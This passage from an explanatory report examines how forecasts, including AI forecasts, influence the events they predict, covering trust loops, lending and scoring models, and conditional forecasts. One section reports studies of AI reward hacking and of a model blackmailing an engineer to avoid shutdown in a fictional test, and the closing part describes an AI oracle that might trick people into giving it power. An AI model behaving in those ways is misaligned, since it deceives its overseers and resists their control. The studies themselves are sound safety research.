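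- **Breadth** is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the traders' shares of the total position. It is 0 if one trader holds everything and close to 1 if there are many small traders.

Suppose persistence is 1.2, traders buy $80 million and sell $20 million, and ten traders hold equal positions. Consensus is then 0.6 and breadth is 0.9, so the index is 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Nechepurenko gives these values for the contract that paid $1 if Trump won:

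| Event | Immediate price change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

The price changes are observations, but the index values are rough estimates. Nechepurenko worked out persistence and consensus partly from other researchers' verbal descriptions and, without direct figures for breadth, assumed it was the same for all three events. Nechepurenko predicts that the assassination attempt had a strong effect on donors and the media and that the other two events had weak effects, but doesn't test this against donations, endorsements or news coverage.

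The index can also overstate credibility, because a manipulator who buys heavily in a thin market produces one-sided trading, which raises the consensus score. The breadth score offsets this only if the data show that one person is behind the trades. The low score for the debate comes from the contract on Trump winning, so it provides little evidence about the contract on Biden withdrawing, whose price was still rising the next day.

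People also had several markets to choose from. Nechepurenko cites a study by Clinton and Huang in which 93% of markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the most prominent of the three. The platforms asked different questions, so these percentages don't reliably compare their accuracy. But their prices for the same event also differed for long periods. A researcher measuring the influence of "the market" would first need to know which price each donor saw.

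A better test would use a price that moved for reasons unrelated to the election. Something similar happened on the night of the 2018 congressional elections, when the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republican price on PredictIt then rose above 50% and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

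The error is some evidence that the forecast moved the markets, although traders may have misread the same vote counts themselves. It is not evidence about donors or politicians. A similar error during a campaign, combined with hourly donation records, could show whether they react too.

### Training text about misaligned AI

Predictions about AI might affect AI systems as well as people. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Some researchers worry that models trained on such text could learn to behave like the AI it describes. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where "misalignment" means that an AI's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

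In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and acted badly in one version and well in the other.

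The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions, such as whether to design a successor to be loyal to its developers or to itself. Some questions matched situations in the added documents. Others involved situations deliberately kept out of the documents, to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

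| Training text | Questions matching the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about misaligned AI raised the model's misalignment by only six points on the matching questions and did not raise it on the others. Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to the other questions. Removing text about AI also reduced misalignment, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models somewhat more misaligned. But the model trained without text about AI had also seen little about the situations in the questions, so it may have understood its choices less well.

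Developers usually follow this kind of training with post-training, which teaches a model to be a helpful assistant. After post-training, and when instructed to behave well, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

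*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, had reported a similar effect for models that earn a good score by cheating, without doing what the user wanted. The researchers wrote documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this, but gave no examples. Training on these documents raised the rate of cheating from 4.7% to 9.1% in one model and from 4.1% to 7.2% in another. Documents claiming that Claude never cheats lowered the rates to 3.5% and 2.9%. Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, though some smaller ones remained.

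OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of Tice and colleagues' experiment in March 2026 with a larger model that also had extensive training in reasoning. Training on documents with examples of good or bad behaviour had the expected effects on questions like those in the original study. In more realistic tests, where the models chatted with users or carried out tasks, the two versions did not differ consistently, and the one trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more alert to questions of good behaviour.

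Training on positive text about AI has had a larger effect in at least one realistic test. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI does in fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents taught those principles as well as describing good behaviour, so changed expectations about how AI behaves may explain only part of the improvement.

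### How training differs from belief

Depositors react to a forecast of a bank's failure because they believe it or expect others to, but training text can influence a model without being believed. Training adjusts a model to better predict that text. If the text often shows AI assistants scheming, a model asked to continue a conversation as an AI assistant may produce scheming, because that is a likely continuation. This can happen even if the text is plainly fiction.

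This only loosely fits King and Mertens's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires someone to find a prediction credible enough to use. Most of the documents in these experiments described what AI systems did in particular situations, or what Claude is supposedly like, and were not forecasts. None of the experiments tested whether publishing an estimate, such as a 20% chance that AI systems will deceive their developers by 2030, makes the outcome more likely.

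The timing also differs, because depositors can react to a forecast within hours, while a document can influence only models trained after it was written. Developers therefore have a chance to remove the text, add better examples, or correct the behaviour in post-training. Forecasters have no similar way to change how the public will react before they publish.

### Comparing the effects

These studies measured different things, so their effects are only roughly comparable. The table includes only controlled comparisons.

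| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naito and Shirado, box games | An AI predictor instead of a random device | 15 and 28 points more people took one box |
| Naito and Shirado, imaginary situations | A prediction by an AI or a human expert instead of none | 16 points (AI) and 26 points (human) more choices to give up a benefit |
| Rothschild and Malhotra | Stated public support of 80% instead of 20% | 8 points more support |
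| Tice and colleagues, before post-training | Added documents about misaligned AI | 6 points more misaligned choices on matching questions, none on others |
| Hu and colleagues, before post-training | Added documents claiming that Claude cheats | 3 and 4 points more cheating |

The largest effects are from the studies by Naito and Shirado, in which people's rewards depended on the prediction. The polling experiment is closer to ordinary forecasting, because people saw a number and could ignore it without penalty. Its effect was much smaller, even though the researchers changed the number by 60 points.

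A small change in behaviour can have a large effect on the chance of an event. Suppose raising a candidate's published chance of winning by ten points gains the candidate 0.1% of the vote, and the final vote share typically differs from the forecast by about three points. In a tied race, the extra votes raise the chance of winning by about 1.3 points, so the reaction function has a slope of 0.13. If the candidate is forecast to win 54% of the vote, the same gain raises the chance by only about half a point. Even a precise measurement of how voters react would therefore not give the slope for every race.

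A forecast can change an event only if people see it, believe it, and act differently because of it, in large enough numbers to affect the outcome. The experiments provide some evidence on belief and individual choices, mostly from surveys and games with small stakes, but almost none on whether those choices change real outcomes. The bank failures, loans and medical decisions discussed earlier have real consequences, but researchers did not randomly assign the forecasts in those cases.

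The final link is the effect of a forecast's outcome on trust in the next forecast. Naito and Shirado's five-round game hints that people trust predictions more as they come true, but the game lasted only minutes and the predictions were fake. None of these studies randomly published or withheld a working AI forecaster's probabilities and compared the outcomes.

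## Why greater accuracy can give a forecast more influence

An AI forecaster that becomes more accurate may also gain more influence over the events it forecasts. People trust a forecaster whose predictions have come true, so they act on its next forecasts. If their actions help those forecasts come true as well, the forecaster earns still more trust. This loop depends on four premises:

1. A good record makes people trust a forecaster.
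2. People who trust a forecast act on it.
3. Enough people act to change the chance of the event.
4. The changed outcomes improve the forecaster's record.

Véliz worries about forecasters that have direct power over the outcome and so don't need anyone's trust to influence it. Other forecasters can affect events only through the people who follow their forecasts.

### Earning trust

A good record increases trust, but only if people can see it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser who argued for one of the answers. When people learned the right answer after each discussion, they later followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without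 this feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

People also tended to rely heavily on the AI at first, and to rely on it less only after they saw it make mistakes. People may therefore trust an AI forecaster a good deal before it has a track record, and a good record may mainly help it keep that trust.

People can soon check a forecast about next month's election, but they have to wait 14 years to check one about the rate of colds in 2040. A track record can therefore build up quickly only on short-range questions, and people may then trust long-range forecasts too, even though the record provides little evidence of their accuracy.

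AI systems also change faster than they can build a track record. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in the interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a year-long tournament is a good way to find the best human forecasters, because people don't improve much in a year. An AI tested this way is out of date by the time the tournament ends. FutureSearch published stock rankings in August 2025 that looked very good ten months later, but Schwarz says this shows only that the method was good when the rankings were published.

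Alexander expects people to trust AI forecasts for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, people often object that nobody could know such a precise number. They may accept the same number from an AI because they are used to science fiction in which machines think that way, and they may be less likely to suspect it of disliking the candidate. An AI is also a product with a brand. Nate Silver is well known as a good forecaster, but few people can hire him, whereas anyone could consult and cite a well-known AI.

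Alexander adds that an AI forecaster isn't after the user's money. Traders on prediction markets often are, and some profit when a question's official wording doesn't mean what most readers think. This reason to trust the AI is weaker if the AI's company bets on its own forecasts, as some do. A company that holds shares in a firm gains if its customers read an optimistic forecast about the firm and buy shares too.

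Experiments have produced different results on whether people trust AI more than they trust other people. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65% of the time, and a good record increased the AI's influence more than the humans'. But the human advisers were other participants. In Naito and Shirado's hypothetical situations, a human expert's prediction had more influence than an AI's. People may well trust an AI more than a stranger but less than an expert.

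### From trust to action

People who trust an AI more tend to follow its advice more. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between the two when people checked facts with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more also used the evidence behind its answers less. The study didn't vary trust at random, so something else, such as a lack of interest in the task, could explain part of both results. But if trust does make people check less, they are less likely to notice errors by a forecaster with a good record.

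According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the founders of the forecasting company Preseen find that hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts because they can profit from a good one immediately. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the rival company Mantic, thinks AI forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, since some of Mantic's customers trade on them. Mantic has also worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector.

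Outside finance, a good forecasting record has often failed to persuade people. The LessWrong essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* notes that the British prime minister's office created a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. It lists several common explanations, including that powerful people dislike having their own predictions tracked and that a good average record doesn't reassure someone who has to make a single high-stakes decision. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent close to $100 million on forecasting without tangible gains.

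These complaints are mostly about human forecasts, which are slow and expensive. AI removes the cost but not the other obstacles. Alexander points out that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, so one more expert may not change much. Alexander adds that well-informed people keep repeating false claims that a chatbot could correct in a moment. In November Alexander still thought it was hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously.

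Alexander also rejected an AI forecast the first time one was really unwelcome. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance, and Preseen's a 2.2% chance, of a US–China treaty that would slow AI development and check compliance by monitoring data centres. Alexander belongs to a movement that had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was too unusual for AI forecasters to handle well.

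That could be a reasonable judgement, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. It also kept the forecast from fulfilling itself. If the movement had believed the forecast and given up, the treaty would have become less likely, and its failure would have made the forecasters look accurate.

Alexander is more hopeful about the long run. Some bad predictions by experts in the late 2010s and early 2020s reduced public trust in expertise, so a series of accurate AI predictions might gradually restore it. This applies the trust loop's first premise to a whole society, and nobody has tested it.

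### How many followers it takes

The third premise depends on who decides the event and how many of them follow the forecast, which experiments on individuals can't show.

Suppose many small companies each depend on a loan from a single lender, and a company fails if its lender refuses to renew the loan. A share *w* of lenders follow a well-known forecaster. They refuse if she gives the company at least a 50% chance of failing, and renew otherwise. The other lenders ignore forecasts and refuse 20% of the time.

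If she publishes a low forecast, all her followers renew, so a company fails only if its lender is not a follower and refuses. The chance of failure is then 0.2(1 − *w*), which is never above 20%, so a low self-consistent forecast always exists. If she publishes a high forecast, all her followers refuse, and the chance of failure is *w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), or 0.2 + 0.8*w*. This is a self-consistent forecast only if it is at least 50%, because her followers would renew if she published a lower one. That requires *w* to be at least 37.5%.

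| Share of lenders who follow | Low self-consistent forecast | Its expected Brier score | High self-consistent forecast | Its expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | None | – |
| 25% | 15% | 0.13 | None | – |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.07 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.02 | 92% | 0.07 |

The forecaster's skill is the same in every row. She knows how often lenders refuse and how many of them follow her, but nothing about any particular company. If she always publishes the low forecast, her score still improves from 0.16 to 0.02 as the share of lenders who follow her rises from zero to 90%. Each improvement could attract more followers, which would improve her score again. Fewer companies also fail as her following grows.

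Publishing high forecasts is a slower way for a forecaster to build a reputation. When 37.5% of lenders follow her, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, much worse than the 0.16 she would get with no followers. In this example, she can cause failures with a modest following, but the high forecast scores better than 0.16 only when more than 75% of lenders follow her.

With 90% of lenders following her, she could even seem to have great insight. Suppose she tosses a coin for each company and publishes 92% if it lands heads and 2% if it lands tails. Companies given a 92% forecast fail 92% of the time and those given 2% fail 2% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated and her expected Brier score is about 0.05. Expert forecasters are usually expected to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and she appears to do so extremely well. But 47% of the companies now fail instead of 20%, and the coin toss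 determined which ones were at high risk.

The figure of 37.5% applies only to this example, because real followers rarely all react at the same threshold and most events depend on more than one person's decision. But something similar happens whenever enough people copy a forecast, and it affects how others interpret the forecasting record. Naito and Shirado suggest that anyone who looked only at the results of their five-round game might conclude that the AI was good at predicting people, although it was the players who had adapted.

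### Followers who prevent the event

Gaining followers makes a forecaster less accurate if they try to prevent what she predicts. Suppose each company in a different group has an 80% chance of failing unless its lender rescues it, and lenders who follow the forecaster rescue any company she gives at least a 50% chance of failing. If no lenders follow her, a forecast of 80% is correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If 60% of lenders follow her, only 32% of the companies fail and her score worsens to 0.45.

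She can't correct the forecast for the second group of companies either, because no published forecast is correct once more than 37.5% of lenders follow her. The school that helps only students above a risk threshold has the same problem. A forecast of 50% or higher leads to too many rescues for it to be correct, and a lower one leads to none. This is the same level of trust that made a self-fulfilling warning possible for the first group.

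If lenders judged her by her score, she would lose followers until her warnings became accurate again, so this loop would limit her influence. If they noticed instead that she had saved 48 companies in every 100, they might trust her even more. The fourth premise therefore holds only for forecasts that people help to fulfil.

In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026) applies this reasoning to the investor Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway outperformed the stock market for decades. When Buffett buys a share, other investors copy him and the price rises. If he pays $30 and the price goes to $33, followers may still be right to buy, because he probably expects a much larger gain. His choice has partly fulfilled itself, but the price will fall again if the company's earnings disappoint.

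A warning from Buffett could be self-defeating. Private equity firms invest in companies whose shares don't trade publicly. Suppose they have ten projects of equal size, with expected returns of 15%, 14% and so on down to 6%, for an average of 10.5%. Buffett says private equity is a poor investment, and his followers withdraw half the money. If the firms can tell good projects from bad ones, they drop the worst five, and the remaining five return 13% on average. The industry now earns less in total but more on each dollar, so Buffett seems to have been wrong.

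When investors first withdraw, the value of private equity firms falls, which seems to confirm the warning. The higher returns come later. The same warning could therefore fulfil itself as a forecast about the next six months but defeat itself as a forecast about the next ten years.

Levmore thinks false alarms of this kind unfairly damage a forecaster's reputation, and self-fulfilling forecasts unfairly improve it. But Levmore expects self-negation to fade in markets, because investors who have seen the pattern several times will sell and then buy back earlier, until both the forecast and the market price are right. The essay has no data, and Levmore admits it would be hard to isolate the effect of anyone's warning on private equity returns, because they depend on so many other things.

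Followers can also use up the advantage that attracted them. In Levmore's account, an oracle who wants to earn as much as possible will sell advice until the last investment it leads to is unimpressive, and the public's return will then be close to the market's. An AI forecaster that many hedge funds consult would face the same problem. Its forecast that a share is underpriced would come true within minutes and then be worthless to anyone who hadn't yet bought.

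### When different AI systems agree

People who consult different AI forecasters may still act together if the systems make similar forecasts. Suppose that in the lending example, a different 15% of lenders follow each of three systems. No system comes near 37.5% alone. But if all three publish the same high forecast, 45% of lenders refuse to renew. The chance of failure is then 56%, so a forecast of 56% proves correct.

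Older models did largely agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, then calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. With errors this similar, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

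The correlation between the three models' errors doesn't prove that they share the same faults, although Spiro describes them as a single oracle with noise. Two forecasters who both knew the true probability of every event would give identical forecasts, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. Some of the correlation in any such test comes from events that nobody could have predicted. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

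Spiro also looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023 or soon after, the human forecasts had moved somewhat towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as expected when forecasters follow the news. After allowing for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. Human forecasts moved an estimated 0.2 percentage points towards the models' for every 10 points separating them, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

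This is only weak evidence that AI has no influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, with a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to copy an AI. And the models' forecasts date from 2025, while the human ones date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, when nobody could have consulted the models Spiro tested.

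Those models are now old, and Spiro gave them only the question and some background, without search. Newer models still agree a good deal. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts on 113 questions, while Grok 4 and a model Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. They tried every way of combining five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best combination's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place.

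Forecasting companies therefore have a reason to combine models that disagree. But if they all find the same best combination, their customers will again receive similar forecasts. Greater accuracy also makes forecasts more similar, because forecasts that get closer to the true probabilities get closer to one another. As AI forecasters improve, their separate groups of followers would therefore tend to follow similar forecasts.

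### Markets as a common reference

Alexander worries more about AI forecasters that disagree. A company or government might bias an AI, or the AI might pick up bias from its training data. One person's AI might then predict that a candidate would make a good president while another's predicts the opposite, and each side could cite its own AI's forecast.

Alexander's solution is to let the AI systems bet against one another on prediction markets. People could trust the system that wins the most money, or ignore the systems and use the market price. Alexander has long valued prediction markets for being accurate and "canonical", meaning that people on different sides can accept them as a common reference. When any good AI is accurate enough, being canonical matters more. AI also makes the markets cheaper to run, because hundreds of AI agents could research a question that would never be worth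 a human expert's time.

Hundreds of agents may add little accuracy if they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market with ten AI agents that all used the same model and found that together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%). Markets that mix different models might do better, and traders who compete for money have a reason to look for information that others lack. But hundreds of agents could drive a price's error down to the theoretical minimum, as Alexander hopes, only if their mistakes differed.

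The price may also become less trustworthy as more people rely on it. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If enough money depends on a market's price, some traders will try to change the information behind it. Alexander mentions rare cases in which bettors threatened journalists to make them suppress news that would have made the bettors lose.

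A common reference also strengthens the trust loop. If the three AI systems in the lending example give different forecasts, the lenders who follow them act differently, and their effects largely cancel out. If all those lenders switch to the market price, 45% of lenders react to the same number. The market would resolve the disagreement over which forecast to believe, but its price would influence the event more than any one AI did before.

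### Interest rates

Central banks already deal with a version of this problem, because their policies work partly through what people expect them to do. Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, offer a conceptual model in which widely available AI shapes those expectations and produces self-fulfilling economic prophecies. They discuss eight strategies central banks might adopt in response and argue that preparing should be a priority.

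Suppose traders ask AI systems about the next interest-rate decision and most of the systems predict a cut. The traders buy bonds, and long-term borrowing costs fall before the central bank has done anything. If the bank then keeps its rate unchanged, bond prices drop and investors lose money. The bank may decide that cutting would do less harm than surprising investors, even if it hadn't planned to cut.

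The AI systems may in turn base their forecasts on market prices. In the Financial Times test described earlier, the AI's forecast for one Federal Reserve meeting relied heavily on trackers derived from those prices. If traders then act on such forecasts, an expectation can grow stronger without any new information about the economy.

But a central bank has more power over inflation than any forecaster does, and it often wants to prevent what forecasters predict. Suppose inflation will be 1% plus half of whatever rate businesses expect. If they all expect 2%, they will be right. If half of them believe an AI forecast of 4% instead, the average expectation rises to 3% and inflation to 2.5%. Even if all of them believed the forecast, inflation would reach only 3%, and the bank could raise interest rates to bring it down. A forecast of high inflation could therefore push inflation up at first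 and still turn out wrong.

The greater danger may be in the prices of shares and other assets, which depend heavily on what investors expect and which central banks don't set. In a paper on AI and monetary policy, Lenzu warns that AI could inflate these prices and lead many institutions to rely on similar models. Lenzu thinks central banks can keep their objectives but need to adjust how they pursue them. Lenzu's paper and the model by Beretta and colleagues both describe what could happen, and neither measures how much AI forecasts have moved interest rates or prices.

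## Ways to forecast without distorting the answer

A forecast can't influence an event if nobody who could affect the event learns of it, but then hardly anyone can use it. Most methods researchers have proposed therefore still let forecasts influence events. Some make the influence visible by stating which reactions the forecast assumes, and others stop the forecaster from benefiting from that influence.

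### Forecasting each response separately

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that conditional forecasts can be correct where no single forecast is. In their epidemic example, a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. Many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it, so any single number the forecaster publishes will be wrong, as in the earlier school example.

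The forecaster can instead publish a 100% chance of many cases if the government does not order distancing and a 0% chance if it does. Both numbers are correct whatever the government decides. The forecast still leads the government to order distancing, but that no longer makes the forecast wrong.

Boeken and colleagues call the event predicted by a conditional forecast "forecast-invariant" if its probability, given the action people took, doesn't depend on what the forecaster published. This holds if the forecast affects the event only through the stated action and nothing else affects both the action and the event. If we know which things can affect which, but not how, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if these two conditions hold.

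Real epidemics may not meet the requirement. Suppose a town would have 10,000 cases without a distancing order, and a health agency publishes that figure. Some people then stay home without waiting for an order, and the town has 6,000 cases. The agency could add voluntary precautions to the condition and publish four forecasts, one for each combination of order and precautions. But each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, so ten conditions need 1,024.

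The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, publishes temperature projections for several levels of emissions. Its reports can hardly affect the temperature except by changing what people emit, so they should do little to distort the projection for any given level.

### Scoring only the chosen action

Once people choose an action, they can't find out what would have happened under the others, and a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose a hospital has two treatments and always uses the one with the higher forecast chance of recovery. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. If the forecaster reports these chances accurately, the hospital uses A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she gives the accurate 25% for B but falsely says 20% for A, the hospital uses B and never tests her forecast for A, so her expected score improves to 0.19.

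As in the petrol example, she gains by making the outcome easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt these numbers from earlier work, prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when the target is forecast-invariant.

One remedy is to choose partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes markets that forecast the result of each possible action, combined with a rule for choosing among the actions. If the rule gives every action some chance of being chosen and adjusts the payouts for that chance, traders do best by being honest. Suppose the hospital gives 90% of patients the treatment with the higher forecast and 10% the other, then divides each penalty by the chance of using that treatment. Penalties on the less-used treatment are multiplied by ten, which makes up for their rarity. The forecaster's average penalty is then the sum of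 the expected penalties for both treatments, which is about 0.44 if she is honest and 0.53 if she says 20% for A.

The drawback is that one patient in ten gets the worse treatment, and a government can't decide at random whether to go to war. Random choice is easier to accept when it only decides what to check. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this for forecasts of whether scientific results will hold up when someone repeats the study. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, and forecasts on the chosen studies would then pay 20 times as much.

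Another remedy is to reward the forecaster when patients recover. She then wants the hospital to use A, but she could still get it to do so with inaccurate forecasts, such as 90% for A and 10% for B. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that she never gains by steering the hospital to a worse treatment. This makes her forecast for the chosen treatment honest, but still not her forecast for the other one. Rewarding an AI system for results also gives up much of the appeal of an oracle, which is supposed to report on the world without trying to change it.

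Boeken and colleagues' last proposal is to subtract the irreducible uncertainty from the score, so that the forecaster can't gain by reducing that uncertainty. Suppose the petrol forecaster publishes 0% in 100 similar towns and 20 have shortages. Her Brier score is 0.20, of which about 0.16 is irreducible, leaving a penalty of about 0.04. If she publishes 40% and 40 towns have shortages, the penalty is about zero. This method needs many similar events, and it doesn't distinguish between two self-consistent forecasts. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 5% and 95% would both have a penalty of zero.

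### Elections and recessions

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad whoever is in power.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession before the election. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a recession and 40% of the time otherwise. Whoever wins, a recession continues into the following year 70% of the time, and if there was no recession, one starts 10% of the time.

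| Chance of a recession next year | Opposition wins | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the election result | 37.7% | 17.5% |
| If there was a recession before the election | 70% | 70% |
| If there was no recession before the election | 10% | 10% |
| Average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each was beforehand | 28% | 28% |

The first row is a correct conditional forecast, but a voter might conclude from it that the opposition more than doubles the risk of a recession. The last row gives the causal answer, which is that the result makes no difference.

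Forecast invariance fails for the same reason. If publishing the forecast ensured that the opposition won whatever the state of the economy, the chance of a recession after an opposition victory would fall from 37.7% to 28%, and the forecast would be wrong even though it hadn't affected the economy.

Conditional prediction markets usually refund all bets if the condition isn't met, so their prices reflect only cases where it is met, for whatever reason. Dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that such markets have the same problems as observational studies.

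AI forecasters can give equally misleading answers. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced models by the end of 2026. The model answered 62% with a pause and 8% without one, though it did not think a pause would cause a disaster. It gave the legislation only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that Congress would act so abruptly only after a great shock, which would probably involve damage too.

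The experts Alexander spoke to suggest building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, as in the table. People couldn't forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, but an AI system could at modest cost. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

FutureSearch's simpler approach is to tell its AI system to imagine advising someone who is about to choose, and to forecast the outcome of each option, including how other people would react. FutureSearch expects this to work if one person is deciding, supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity considering a grant meets these conditions but Congress does not, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed the example about the pause. It judged the method by reading the system's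 reasoning, which can show that the system avoided an obvious confusion but not that its estimates are right.

### How well AI forecasts causes

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. Alexander's contacts thought AI was still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average intelligent person. They expected it to improve gradually, and expected a new test to give a better measure within a few months.

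AI has done better at predicting the results of experiments. In an experiment, researchers choose who gets a treatment, usually at random, so the difference between groups is a causal effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the results. The models could not search the web, and the results came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082.

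These benchmarks are simple, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat an expert economist. A few papers also account for much of the total error. But the result is direct evidence that a language model can estimate causal effects, not just correlations, at least when it is given a detailed plan of exactly who will get what.

National policies are rarely tested in randomised trials, so the Forecasting Research Institute has turned to Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe the method in *ForecastBench-Sim*. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60. The researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on and score the forecast against the outcome. They can also ask ordinary questions about the unchanged game, and could ask conditional ones by checking which events tend to occur together across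 many games. Using all three kinds of question would show separately how well a model predicts events, correlations and causal effects.

In a pilot with nine models, the researchers switched a civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Every model's forecasts for the changed games were more accurate, on average, when it knew about the change. The researchers also checked that Claude Opus 4.5 was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". A meaningless condition barely changed its Brier score (from 0.169 to 0.165), but the switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. The model therefore reacted to the content, but its score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

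Lee and colleagues call these results demonstrations. A single replay can't separate the effect of a change from luck, so they suggest playing on from the same position many times with different random numbers. Freeciv is also much simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules. Those players don't read the forecasts, so the game can test whether AI understands causes but not how it handles the influence of its forecasts.

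### Forecasts for a world where nobody reads them

The counterfactual oracle is designed to remove the reward for steering events with a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a very capable system might word its answers to trick people into giving it more power. In their design, a random process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward.

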